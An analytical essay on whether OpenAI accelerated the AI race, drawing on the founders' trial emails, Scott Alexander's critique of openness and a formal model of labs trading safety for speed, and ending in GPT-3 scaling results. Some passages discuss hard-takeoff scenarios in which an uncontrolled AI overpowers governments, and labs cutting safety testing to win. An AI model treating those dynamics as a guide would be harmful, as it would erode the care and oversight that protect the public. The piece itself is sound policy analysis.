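# Whether OpenAI accelerated the AI race it was founded to restrain

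## What speeding up an AI race means and how to test for it

OpenAI is an American AI company best known for ChatGPT. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and a group of researchers founded it as a nonprofit in December 2015, largely because they feared that Google would build advanced AI alone and with too little care. Critics now say that OpenAI helped create the race its founders meant to prevent. They argue that its founding, its GPT models and the launch of ChatGPT drew more companies into the field and left less time to make the technology safe. Defenders reply that the race was coming anyway, and that OpenAI made it more careful than it would have been otherwise.

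OpenAI's stated aim is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Most of its progress has come from large language models, the kind of model behind ChatGPT. These are neural networks, programs that learn by adjusting billions of internal numbers, and developers train them to predict text. Researchers use training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model, as a rough measure of scale. GPT-3, which OpenAI published in 2020, took about 3 × 10²³ calculations to train.

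A frontier laboratory is an organisation that trains AI models among the most capable of their time. Because that standard keeps rising, a laboratory that stops improving its models drops off the frontier. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic are all frontier laboratories. Demis Hassabis co-founded DeepMind in London, and Google bought it in 2014. According to Fortune, the sale inspired Musk and Altman to join forces. Dario Amodei and other former OpenAI employees started Anthropic in 2021, and they describe its purpose as building systems that people can rely on and researching AI's opportunities and risks.

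The main dates are these:

- 2014: Google buys DeepMind.
- December 2015: Altman, Musk and others found OpenAI.
- 2017: Google researchers publish the transformer, the neural network design behind almost all later large language models.
- 2018: OpenAI publishes a charter setting out its principles for building AGI.
- 2019 and 2020: OpenAI announces GPT-2 and then the much larger GPT-3.
- 2021: former OpenAI staff found Anthropic.
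- 30 November 2022: OpenAI launches ChatGPT, which reaches an estimated 100 million monthly users by January, as The Jerusalem Post recalled in *ChatGPT's launch changed world of artificial intelligence forever* (2026).
- 2023: OpenAI releases GPT-4, Google merges DeepMind with another of its research groups, and Musk starts a rival company, xAI.
- May 2026: a federal jury finds that Musk sued OpenAI too late, and the judge dismisses the case.
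- July 2026: after a security breach involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, Altman says that developers "may have to pace" their work, and some OpenAI researchers sign a petition called "Pacing the Frontier", as Axios reported in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).
- September 2026: OpenAI announces that it has reached its goal of an "automated research intern", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Its chief scientist says he hopes the industry slows down, as Kahn wrote in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (2026).

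### What "accelerated the race" can mean

Here, a race means competition in which each laboratory gains by being first and may cut time or care to get there. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) describes how such a race can reduce spending on safety. If one company spends less on safety, security and impact evaluation to move faster, its expected place in the race improves and everyone else's gets worse, which gives the others a reason to cut the same spending. In the extreme case, they keep cutting until even the winner barely gains from having won. OpenAI's charter had already expressed the same concern about "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions", in a passage quoted in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025).

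When people say that OpenAI accelerated this race they may mean any of three things, and they often slide between them.

- Earlier arrival: AI abilities appeared sooner than they otherwise would have.
- More competitors: more organisations took part.
- Less care: each organisation put less time or money into safety than it otherwise would have.

One of these can change without the others. In a hypothetical case, laboratories A and B are both on course to finish the same powerful model in January 2030, and both plan to test it for six months before release. A then publishes a training method that saves everyone a year. Both now finish in January 2029, but there are still two laboratories, and both still test for six months.

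Run it again without the new method. This time a striking demonstration by A persuades investors to fund a third laboratory, C. It hires engineers away from A and B and buys chips that they would have bought, so nobody finishes before January 2030. But all three now worry about coming last, and they cut testing to two months. There are more competitors and there is less care, while the model exists on exactly the date it always would have. (The public does get it four months sooner, so it helps to say whether "arrived" means finished in the laboratory or released.)

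In practice the three probably reinforce one another, though how strongly is an open question. Economists have long known that competition can raise innovation up to a point and lower it beyond that, so more competitors need not mean earlier arrival. The link from more competitors to less care has somewhat better support, mostly from theory. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites work by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, who found that splitting an industry among more firms moves a fixed pool of resources towards speed. The paper's own model separates three reasons why laboratories race: they discount the future, they share a danger whose harm no single laboratory fully bears, and they want to beat each other to the prize. I think the first reason is awkward for critics of OpenAI, since Google would have discounted the future even with no rivals.

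The experimental evidence is thinner. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), paired participants chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. Falling behind pushed them towards the unsafe option. The participants were playing a game, with no company or product at stake, and the pressure came from trailing a rival rather than from having many rivals.

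### The counterfactual test

Testing whether OpenAI accelerated the AI race requires comparing what happened with the counterfactual, which is what would probably have happened if OpenAI had not existed or had acted differently. The pull-forward is the number of months by which an action made an event happen earlier. If a company launches a product in November 2022, and a similar product would otherwise have appeared in May 2023, the pull-forward is six months.

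The date a development happened is on record, but the date it would have happened without the supposed acceleration is always an estimate. Evidence for that estimate can come from what rivals already had, from trends in training compute, or from what rivals later said they had been planning. For example, NDTV reported that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told an interviewer that "in a different world" Google would probably have launched its own chatbot "maybe a few months down the line". His account is useful because he knew the plans, but he also has an interest in Google seeming only slightly late, and he conceded that its chatbot still had many problems at the time.

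The choice of counterfactual also matters. A world without OpenAI is very different from one in which OpenAI existed but did not release ChatGPT in 2022. Without OpenAI, many of its researchers would have worked at Google or in universities, and some might have started their own company.

Bringing one event forward also doesn't bring AGI forward by the same amount. Paul Christiano worked at OpenAI on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards answers that people rate highly. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), he guessed "wildly" that his work there from 2017 to 2020 sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent over that period and brought powerful AI closer by perhaps a few days.

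Conjecture's *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023), a reply from an AI safety company, objects that small early gains can have large effects later because progress is exponential. Under steady exponential growth, a one-time gain does produce a widening gap in capability, but it brings every later threshold forward by the same amount of time. If capability doubles every 12 months and a new technique raises it by 10 percent overnight, every later threshold arrives 12 × log₂(1.1), or about 1.7, months earlier, whether it was one year away or ten. The time saved is larger for more distant thresholds only if the technique also raises the growth rate, for instance by attracting money. If doubling then takes 11 months, a threshold five doublings away arrives after 55 months instead of 60, and one ten doublings away after 110 instead of 120. Much of the argument about OpenAI therefore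 depends on whether it gave the field a one-time push or made it grow faster.

### When someone else was about to do it

OpenAI's launch of ChatGPT had consequences, but if another laboratory had been a month from launching the same thing, most of those consequences would have happened a month later anyway. The launch would then be a real cause that mattered little. Historians of science call it multiple discovery when several people reach the same idea independently, as Newton and Leibniz did with calculus.

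Independent discovery is less common than the famous examples suggest. In *How common is independent discovery?*, Clancy reviewed attempts to measure it. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 1.2 percent said someone had already beaten them to their current project. If people are on average halfway through a project, the risk over a whole project is about 2.5 percent. A study of structural biology, where researchers deposit their results before publication, found that 2.9 percent of proteins involved independent discovery. For American patents, the share was around 0.02 percent.

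Clancy then used this to estimate roughly how long an abandoned idea would go unpublished. If there is a 2 to 3 percent chance each year that someone else publishes it, the chance that nobody has done so after 20 years is 0.98²⁰ to 0.97²⁰, or about 67 to 54 percent, so most ordinary ideas would still be unpublished.

Clancy points out a large limitation of this calculation, which is that it treats all ideas alike, although rediscovery is relatively common for ideas that people already know will be big. Chatbots and larger language models look like strong candidates for that group, since Google had the transformer, the chips and the staff. But if OpenAI's results persuaded other laboratories that the idea was big, the fact that many pursued it afterwards is poor evidence that they would have done so anyway. Clancy also notes that once a discovery is public, the people best placed to rediscover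 it stop trying.

Laboratories also learn from each other, which makes it harder to tell which one was responsible for what. An article in Lawfare argues that AI knowledge spreads so readily that a leader who speeds up often speeds up its competitors too. Google published the transformer in 2017, and OpenAI, then a small laboratory, used it to overtake Google.

The counterfactual test can miss effects that laboratories have jointly. If two laboratories would each have launched in the same month, removing either one changes nothing, so the test assigns both an effect of zero, although there would have been no launch without the pair. Conjecture makes a moral version of this point, arguing that if every researcher reasons that someone else would soon have done the work, their small accelerations add up. Christiano worries about the opposite error. In the discussion under his post, he complained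 that people credit OpenAI's existence, Google's decisions, Microsoft's investment and the transformer with effects that together far exceed the variation in AI investment there is to explain. The complaint is fair but easy to overstate, because the combined effect of independent factors is usually smaller than the sum of their sizes. A hundred independent factors that each shift investment up or down by $10 billion produce a typical swing of only $100 billion, rather than $1 trillion.

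### The two positions

The case against OpenAI is that it set off the race or made it much worse. Musk now holds a version of this view. In *Elon Musk says OpenAI was meant to challenge Google, not dominate AI* (2026), The News International reported his claim that he backed OpenAI to offset Google, and that the effort, along with Anthropic's later split from OpenAI, ended up speeding up the race. Musk was there at the start, but he runs a competitor and has sued OpenAI for $150 billion, so his word alone should not count for much. Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* explains some critics' anger with an analogy in which environmentalists have solar power on track for 2045, and then an oil company invents a fuel that will put the major cities under water by 2031. *Doomers have lost the AI fight* (Axios, 2024) argued that every one of Altman's competitors had embraced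 his belief in releasing AI quickly so that society could benefit and adapt, but that does not show they got the idea from OpenAI.

The defence is that Google and others were already working towards similar systems, and that OpenAI's involvement made the development of AI safer. OpenAI argues that having capable systems early speeds up research on keeping AI under control and gives society time to adjust. Christiano makes a related argument about RLHF. He thinks withholding it would have led people to underestimate AI for longer, and that change would have been faster and more abrupt once they realised what it could do. He also thinks the most useful safety work happens when researchers can study systems that are close to being dangerous.

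This defence can hold even if OpenAI brought AGI forward. Preparation time is the gap between when people start to take the danger seriously and when it arrives. Suppose OpenAI made people take the danger seriously 24 months earlier and made AGI arrive 6 months earlier. The world would then have 18 more months to prepare. If the two numbers were reversed, it would have 18 fewer. Critics and defenders can agree on every date in the timeline above and still disagree about whether OpenAI lengthened or shortened preparation time.

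Even if AI was inevitable, as OpenAI's defenders sometimes argue, it does not follow that it had to arrive in the 2020s, from this many companies, or with only this much testing before each release. Dubach's *Do Not Disturb My Circles* quotes Hassabis as saying that if he had had his way "we would have left it in the lab for longer", and describes his hope for a decade or two of methodical work by scientists collaborating across the world. That path would also lead to AGI, some years later and with much more checking along the way. It may never have been open, since it needed every other capable company to wait. But anyone who argues this has to show which rivals would have gone ahead, and when.

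## The founding of OpenAI in 2015 as a competitor to Google

Sam Altman proposed what became OpenAI in an email to Elon Musk on 25 May 2015. Altman then ran Y Combinator, which invests in start-ups, and Musk ran Tesla and SpaceX. Altman wrote that it was "almost definitely not" possible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a Manhattan Project for AI that would recruit many of the 50 or so best researchers and hold the technology on the world's behalf through a nonprofit. Musk replied that it was probably worth a conversation.

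The exchange is public because Musk sued OpenAI in 2024, accusing its leaders of abandoning the nonprofit mission. The case, Musk v. Altman, went to trial in Oakland, California, in April 2026, and the court released years of the founders' private messages as exhibits. Field lists and summarises them in *All the evidence unveiled so far in Musk v. Altman*. Musk lost because he had sued too late, so the verdict did not settle any question about OpenAI's purpose or an AI race.

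The emails from the trial are better evidence than the testimony because they date from before OpenAI had any success and long before the lawsuit. But each side chose messages that helped its case, and some are still partly redacted. Altman's May email also sought backing from Musk, who already feared Google, so Altman had a reason to make Google its focus.

### What the founders wanted

In June 2015 Altman sent Musk a fuller plan. The laboratory would "create the first general AI and use it for individual empowerment", which he described as the distributed version of the future and probably the safest one. Safety would be "a first-class requirement". Altman, Musk, Bill Gates and two other technology billionaires would decide what was good for the world when that was not obvious. Musk answered, "Agree on all." In October Altman suggested a safety board to act as a "second key" for releasing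 anything dangerous, and in November he proposed bylaws requiring the board to approve the release of any technology that might compromise humanity's safety.

Musk wrote mostly about DeepMind. He first wanted to name the laboratory "Freemind", as the opposite of "Deepmind's one-ring-to-rule-them-all approach". PC Gamer's *Elon Musk, Sam Altman and the world's billionaires are terrified of the Google AI genius* quotes a February 2016 email in which he wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be really bad news. *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*, which OpenAI (2024) published to defend itself against the lawsuit, includes another message from that month. In it, Musk guessed that DeepMind's chance of "creating a deep mind" would probably pass 10 percent within two or three years, which was much too early if he meant anything like AGI.

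The reasons for the fear are harder to establish. *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that Musk testified that OpenAI began with an insult from Larry Page, Google's co-founder, who had shrugged off the risks of AI and called him a "specieist" for favouring humans over digital forms of life. Musk had also tried to buy DeepMind in early 2014 and lost to Google, so he had a grievance against the company as well as a fear about AI. The emails show that he was still privately anxious about DeepMind three years after OpenAI's founding, which suggests the fear was sincere. They can't show whether he was more worried that Google would be careless or that Google would be in charge instead of him.

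His co-founders came to suspect the latter. In September 2017, the founders were negotiating over a for-profit company. Greg Brockman, now OpenAI's president, and Ilya Sutskever, a star researcher the founders had hired away from Google, wrote to Musk that OpenAI's goal was "to avoid an AGI dictatorship". Musk worried that Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, could create one, and so did they. They argued that it would therefore be a bad idea to build a structure in which Musk could become a dictator himself. At least two of the founders thus objected to one person controlling AGI, even when that person was on their side.

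In November 2015, three weeks before the launch, Brockman said he wanted OpenAI "to enter the field as a neutral group", which would collaborate widely and shift the conversation towards humanity winning rather than any one company. He also thought neutrality was the best way to become a leading research institution. Musk liked the draft announcement but thought its $100 million funding figure would sound hopeless next to what Google and Facebook were spending. He proposed announcing $1 billion and promised to cover whatever others did not. He eventually gave about $38 million, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk*.

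OpenAI's neutrality was under strain even before its launch was announced. On the morning of the launch, 11 December 2015, Altman told Musk he had just heard that DeepMind would make everyone at OpenAI "massive counteroffers" the next day to kill the project. DeepMind's people were already cornering OpenAI's recruits at NIPS, the field's main conference. Altman asked whether he could raise everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. According to an email Brockman wrote in February 2016, OpenAI raised the founding team's salaries from $175,000 to $275,000 the day after the launch and asked each of them to promise personally to ignore all counteroffers.

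OpenAI was paying less than its competitors and relying on its mission to make up the difference. Brockman noted that DeepMind had offered one founding researcher about $250,000 a year, and that Facebook's AI laboratory had made another a verbal offer of around $1.25 million. Altman reported that recruits were saying "bring on the deepmind offers", because DeepMind did not have doing the right thing on its side.

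If there were about 50 top researchers, most of OpenAI's founding team would otherwise have worked at Google or Facebook, or stayed at a university. Hiring them created a new competitor but did not increase the number of researchers in the short run. Higher pay may have drawn more talented students into AI over the following years, but nobody seems to have measured how much of that was due to OpenAI.

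The emails only partly support critics' common assumption that OpenAI's founders wanted to restrain a race. The second key and the bylaws were restraints, at least on paper, but they applied to OpenAI's own releases. Altman also had a public letter calling for AI regulation, but he thought it best to wait until the laboratory was running before publishing it. The clearest plea to slow anyone down came in February 2018 from Shivon Zilis, who advised Musk and OpenAI's leaders. She told Musk that there was little chance of a good future "if someone doesn't slow Demis down". He doubted that he could. Any company in a race would like to slow a competitor, which is different from wanting to slow the race itself.

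In 2015, OpenAI's founders wanted to stop one company from monopolising AGI, which requires at least one more strong laboratory. "Accelerating the race" can mean adding competitors, making AGI arrive earlier, or making laboratories less careful. OpenAI was therefore founded to do the first, and the dispute is over whether it also did the other two.

### Testing the argument for someone other than Google

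Altman argued in the May email that nobody could stop AI, so someone would build it, and that someone had better not be Google. The weak step is assuming that nobody could change how AI developed either, since a new laboratory could still affect when AGI arrived and how much testing came first.

The word "first" also matters. OpenAI could prevent a monopoly by staying close enough to Google to be an alternative, but to be first it had to go faster than Google, however cautious its founders were. Musk certainly read it that way. In February 2016 he wanted the staff to have "a high sense of urgency" and to achieve something significant within six to nine months, so that researchers elsewhere would take notice. That December he wondered whether making OpenAI a nonprofit had been a mistake, because the sense of urgency was not as high.

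Google was also less alone in AI than the argument implies. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said in pre-trial testimony that Google had been by far the dominant company in machine learning around 2015, but that Microsoft was following DeepMind's breakthroughs and looking for a way to take part. Facebook had its own AI laboratory and had offered more for DeepMind than Google did. Microsoft had invested heavily in OpenAI and was a defendant in the trial, so Nadella had some reason to overstate Google's dominance, but less reason to invent Microsoft's own interest. If Facebook and Microsoft would have challenged Google before long, the founders' reason for starting OpenAI was weaker than they thought, and the complaint that they started a race is weaker too.

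Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who blogged as Slate Star Codex, talked to people in the field in December 2015. He also got the impression that competition was heating up, with several teams moving faster than anyone had expected. He did not name the teams, but he was writing within a week of OpenAI's launch, before it had published any research, so he mostly meant teams outside OpenAI.

### Scott Alexander's objection and Sutskever's reply

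OpenAI's first public promise was openness. Sam Altman told the journalist Steven Levy that anything the group developed would be available to everyone, and that many AIs would restrain the occasional bad actor. Scott Alexander's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), published on Slate Star Codex six days after the launch, became the best-known early objection to this approach.

Alexander imagined a race between Dr Good, who will test an AI until confident that it is safe, and Dr Amoral, who just wants to finish first. If they are evenly matched, Dr Amoral wins, because skipping the tests saves time. The hope had been that the best researchers would see the stakes and join Dr Good, giving that side a lead. Publishing everything removes this advantage. Dr Good can work out the basic principles and hold off on building the final system, but Dr Amoral, or any other careless person with enough computers,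 can then download the plans and build it.

He accepted that openness would stop anyone from using sole possession of AI to gain too much power. But he thought this benefit depended on how fast AI improves and how easily people can control it. If AI improves slowly and is easy to control, sharing it spreads power. In a "hard takeoff", where AI goes from the level of an animal to far beyond humans in perhaps a month, people would have hardly any time to use AIs of their own. And if powerful AI is hard to control, it needs careful early testing, which open publication makes impossible to enforce.

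A Google monopoly worried him much less. People had once feared that Microsoft would dominate computing for good, but Apple and Google overtook it. Governments also break up companies that grow too powerful. If an AI could overpower the American government before anyone reacted, the takeoff would be fast, and publishing the research would be a terrible idea. Even Larry Page ruling the world did not seem to him nearly as bad as extinction.

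This part of Alexander's argument is weaker than the rest. A company with the only AGI would have far more influence than Microsoft ever had over the government meant to restrain it, and a slow takeoff would give it years to build that influence without a coup. Alexander also said little about a world in which AI improves over many years but is still hard to control. In that world, a second laboratory would have time to act as a check on the first, but both could also use the time to cut corners on safety.

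On 2 January 2016 Hassabis sent Musk a link to the essay and warned that OpenAI's approach was "actually very dangerous". Earlier releases of the email hid his name, but the trial exhibit, reproduced in Internal Tech Emails' *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026), identifies him as the sender. He wrote that open-sourcing AI was no "panacea that will somehow magically solve the safety problem", and asked for Musk's counter-arguments. Musk forwarded the email to his co-founders, and Sutskever answered within the hour.

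Sutskever didn't dispute the logic. If a hard takeoff happens and safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, he wrote, then sharing everything makes it easy for someone unscrupulous with a lot of hardware to build the unsafe kind. He said OpenAI would become less open as it got closer to building AI. The "Open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and it was "totally OK to not share the science". Sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being, "for recruitment purposes". Musk replied, "Yup."

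Three weeks after the launch, OpenAI's leaders privately expected to stop sharing their work at some point. Brockman was somewhat more open about it that March, when he planned to tell a magazine's fact-checker that it might be better not to share a dangerous technology immediately. Sutskever's reply is a decent answer to the worry about Dr Amoral downloading the plans, but it doesn't address the rest of the problem, because a secretive second laboratory still competes with the first. Alexander had described OpenAI as possibly an act of desperation, a gamble by Dr Good to get ahead of careless rivals. Closing the research later makes that gamble safer only if Dr Good is ahead.

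Nick Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher whose book *Superintelligence* shaped Alexander's essay, distinguished between kinds of openness in a 2016 paper, *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*. According to its abstract, quoted in O'Reilly's *Four short links* (2016), openness about safety measures and a developer's goals is probably good. Openness about source code, scientific results and perhaps capabilities could tighten competition around the time advanced AI arrives, making it more likely that a team cannot win if it uses safety methods that slow it down. For example, a developer with a two-year lead could spend a year on testing and stay ahead, but not if openness had cut its lead to three months.

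Bostrom also saw an advantage in a tighter race. In a passage quoted in Toph's Notes, a reader's notes on the paper, he wrote that it makes one developer less likely to monopolise the benefits, and he cited OpenAI and Musk as holding that view. By shrinking the leader's lead, openness could bring about both what OpenAI's founders hoped for and what Alexander feared.

But open research was already common when OpenAI was founded. Researchers at Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu presented their work at conferences and posted it online, and several of these companies gave away software for building neural networks. OpenAI's publications added to this work and may even have helped Google. Andrej Karpathy, a founding researcher who had moved to Tesla, warned Musk in January 2018 that a laboratory that could not compete with Google but kept publishing "might in fact be making things worse",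 since Google could easily copy its advances and use them at a larger scale.

### A model of teams racing to build AI

Two years before OpenAI existed, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, had put this kind of race into a small mathematical model. Its rules are simple:

- Each team has a capability, c, which is a random number between 0 and some maximum, µ.
- Each team chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
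- A team's score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first. Precautions cost speed, point for point.
- The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.
- Every team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e. The number e measures enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

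Each team then picks the safety level that serves it best given the others' choices, until no team gains by changing its own. Economists call this outcome a Nash equilibrium.

Suppose every team knows every other team's capability, and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by D. The leader wants to be as safe as possible without tempting the runner-up to overtake. If the leader wins with safety s, the runner-up's expected payoff is s × (1 − e). To overtake, the runner-up has to cut its own safety to just below s − D, and since it would then be the winner, its expected payoff would be about s − D. The runner-up does better by overtaking only if s − D is larger than s × (1 − e), or equivalently if s is larger than D/e. The leader therefore chooses a safety level of D/e, or 1 if D/e is more than 1.

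If e = 0.6 and the lead is 0.3, the leader picks 0.3/0.6 = 0.5, which gives an even chance of success or disaster. If the leader picked 0.8, the runner-up could expect 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32 by holding back and about 0.5 by overtaking, so it would overtake. At 0.5, both choices are worth 0.2 to the runner-up, so it has no reason to overtake.

Now let a new laboratory enter, with the old leader's capability at 1.0 and the runner-up's at 0.7:

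| The newcomer's capability | Lead of the strongest team | Its safety level | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| No newcomer | 0.3 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.17 | 83% |
| 1.1 | 0.1 | 0.17 | 83% |
| 1.6 | 0.6 | 1 | 0% |

The middle of this table shows what critics feared. *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, an early essay, argued that however dangerous DeepMind would have been on its own, a credible close competitor made it more dangerous. In the table, a newcomer 0.1 behind the leader cuts the leader's safety from 0.5 to 0.17. The last row shows what the founders hoped for, a newcomer so far ahead that it can choose complete safety. In this example the newcomer improves matters only if it beats the old leader by more than 0.3, the size of the old lead. A newcomer narrowly ahead does as much harm as one narrowly behind, and one far behind has no effect.

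That result is awkward for OpenAI's founders, because none of them had grounds to expect a big win. On launch day Musk told the team that they were "outmanned and outgunned by a ridiculous margin". A newcomer that can't predict how well it will do should expect to do harm, since Armstrong and colleagues' formula, with µ = 1 and e = 0.6, gives an average chance of disaster of 48 percent with two teams and 59 percent with three.

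Those numbers assume that every team knows every other team's capability. In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought real developers were close to the opposite state, in which teams don't know even their own capability because they know their resources but not how hard AI is to build. The safety level with n teams is then µ/(e × n), again capped at 1. For the same µ and e, it is 0.83 with two teams and 0.56 with three, however capable the third turns out to be. The exception to more teams making the race riskier is when teams know only their own capability and skill matters much more than cutting corners. With µ = 4 and e = 0.6, a third team lowers the risk slightly, from about 5.3 to 4.2 percent. Only weak teams take risks then, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams.

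Founders could also help by reducing enmity between laboratories. If Brockman's neutral group had made the laboratories trust one another more, it could have offset the damage from a smaller lead. With a newcomer 0.1 behind, the leader's safety stays at 0.5 if enmity falls from 0.6 to 0.2. Armstrong and colleagues suggested building trust, sharing discoveries and merging projects for this reason. A bidding war over a few dozen researchers probably increased enmity.

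The model leaves out several things that matter here. It has no dates, so it cannot show whether a newcomer brings AGI forward. Each team's capability is fixed, whereas OpenAI strengthened itself and weakened the leader by hiring people from Google. All the teams dislike disaster equally, so none of them can represent Dr Amoral. The model also gives every team the same enmity and ignores how a race unfolds over time, and Armstrong and colleagues mentioned changing both assumptions as possible refinements. The most important gap, for the founders, is that the model leaves out the harm to everyone else if one company succeeds and then keeps control. A safe AGI under a permanent Google dictatorship counts as a full success. Someone who thinks that outcome is nearly as bad as a disaster could accept the numbers in the table and still want OpenAI to exist.

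### How DeepMind saw the newcomer

Hassabis's hope for slow, collaborative work depended on gathering the best AI researchers into one secluded team, a plan people sometimes compared to the Manhattan Project. Altman had used the same comparison for his own plan in his May email. But the two plans needed many of the same 50 people, so they could not both succeed.

Sebastian Mallaby interviewed Hassabis at length for his 2026 book *The Infinity Machine*. In passages quoted in a LessWrong *Book review*, Mallaby writes that believers in a single project saw the founding of OpenAI as "the moment when the serpent brought evil into the garden". Hassabis also felt personally cheated. He had invited Musk and LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman to a meeting of DeepMind's safety board at SpaceX, where they heard DeepMind's plans. In Mallaby's account, they then used what they had heard to double-cross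 him.

Google acted as though OpenAI mattered. Besides the counteroffers, Page, his co-founder Sergey Brin and Hassabis did everything they could to keep Sutskever, according to Musk's pre-trial testimony. Musk also said that Google's loss of Sutskever ended his own friendship with Page. The Verge's *Google's AI architect lived rent-free in Elon Musk's head* (2026) reports that a few months after the launch, Google's policy staff contacted Brockman because they feared OpenAI would persuade the public that keeping AI code private was wrong. These efforts to keep staff and protect Google's reputation are evidence of rivalry in 2015 and 2016, but not of lower safety standards, because none of them involved testing less or releasing sooner.

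The hostility was mutual, and Musk seems to have felt more of it. Brockman testified that Musk was "fixated" on Hassabis, and that the first question he remembered Musk asking at an early dinner about AI was whether Hassabis was evil. After another dinner, this one with Hassabis, Musk wrote that DeepMind was playing the Super Bowl while OpenAI was playing "the Puppy Bowl".

Mallaby leans towards thinking a race was inevitable. His reviewer is unconvinced, partly because the book seems to show Altman and Musk setting one off for reasons that had nothing to do with China. The emails support the reviewer on China. In 2015 and 2016 the adversary is Google, and Musk raised China with Brockman and Sutskever only in July 2017, when he forwarded them a news article about Beijing's AI plans. However, Hassabis's plan for a single, secluded team of scientists was already in trouble by 2014. He sold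 DeepMind to Google because he needed computing power and disliked raising money, and Facebook and Musk had both wanted to buy it. The team could not easily have stayed secluded inside one of the world's largest companies while competitors hired for the same work. OpenAI made the plan less likely to succeed, but it was probably not the only obstacle.

### Musk's account in 2026

In *Elon Musk on AI* (2026), an interview that The Economist published on 23 July, Musk said that creating OpenAI, and Anthropic's later split from it, had "knock-on effects that accelerated AI, which wasn't really my intention". He concluded that "all roads lead to acceleration of AI", and that he could either be sad about it or join in.

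When Musk blamed OpenAI and Anthropic for speeding up AI, he had lost his lawsuit against OpenAI two months earlier and was still competing with it. *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) notes that xAI, now part of SpaceX, had released a new model within the previous month. At the trial, OpenAI's lawyer attributed his complaints to "sour grapes". Blaming the two companies suits him. But he presents himself as the man who created OpenAI, so he is also admitting a mistake, which people seldom do to gain an advantage. He has had this worry since at least April 2016, when he asked Nvidia's chief executive for an early supercomputer for OpenAI and added that he hoped he was not "paving the road to hell with good intentions".

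His two conclusions are hard to reconcile. If acceleration was inevitable, it would have happened without OpenAI, and founding it in 2015 changed little. But if founding OpenAI did accelerate AI, he could have helped keep progress slower by staying out. Inevitability is also the more convenient conclusion for someone who has just rejoined the race.

Musk gave no dates for the acceleration and no estimate of its size, and in 2018 he thought OpenAI hardly mattered. That January he told his co-founders that OpenAI was on "a path of certain failure relative to Google", and OpenAI has published his remark that even merging with Tesla would give it only a small chance of being a counterweight to Google. He left the board in February. In December he said that without a dramatic change in execution and resources, OpenAI's probability of being relevant to DeepMind or Google was "0%. Not 1%", and that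 it would need billions of dollars a year. He was well placed to know how the laboratory was doing. If he was roughly right, founding OpenAI had done little to speed up AI by the end of 2018, and most of the acceleration he now describes came from what OpenAI built afterwards.

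## GPT-2, GPT-3 and the proof that larger models work better

Within 18 months of Musk's December 2018 assessment, OpenAI had made the dramatic change he thought it needed. Earlier in 2018 it had released its first large language model, GPT, which had about 100 million parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) and attracted little attention. GPT-2 followed in February 2019 with 1.5 billion parameters, and GPT-3 in May 2020 with 175 billion.

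The design hardly changed from GPT to GPT-3. According to Big Technology's *The Making of Dario Amodei* (2025), a profile of the researcher who led the GPT-3 project, GPT-2 was effectively a bigger GPT. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which introduced GPT-3, describes its method as much the same as GPT-2's, with a larger model, more text and longer training.

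The models could now do much more without special training. Until then, a developer who wanted a language model to answer quiz questions had to train it further on thousands of examples. With GPT-3, a user could type a few dozen worked examples followed by a new question, and the model would continue the pattern. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, GPT-3 answered 64.3 percent correctly with no examples, 68.0 percent with one and 71.2 percent with many. With many examples, it matched or beat models that had been trained specially for the test and also could not look anything up.

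Brown and colleagues also trained seven smaller models of the same design, starting at 125 million parameters, and gave all eight the same tests. On most tasks, accuracy rose fairly smoothly with size, and larger models usually gained more from the examples. Since little else differed between the models, this is good evidence that size was responsible. GPT-3 still struggled with some tests of reading comprehension and of whether one sentence follows from another. Some test answers had probably appeared in its training text, although the researchers found this made little difference on most tests. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021), a report on a workshop about GPT-3, records that participants found it remarkable that scale alone had produced such abilities. Several expected the trend to continue in much larger models.

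### What ten times more parameters does

OpenAI had reason to expect this result. In January 2020, four months before it published GPT-3, *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) reported scaling laws, which are fitted formulas for how a model's error falls as its size, data and training compute grow.

This error is called the loss. To measure it, researchers show the model text it has not seen and record the probability it gives to each token (a word or piece of a word) that actually comes next. The loss is the average of the negative natural logarithms of those probabilities. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 100 percent would have a loss of 0, and one that gave every correct token a probability of 10 percent would have a loss of −ln(0.1), or about 2.3.

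Kaplan and colleagues trained transformers with anything from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion. When text and training time were plentiful, the loss L depended on the number of parameters N like this:

L = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

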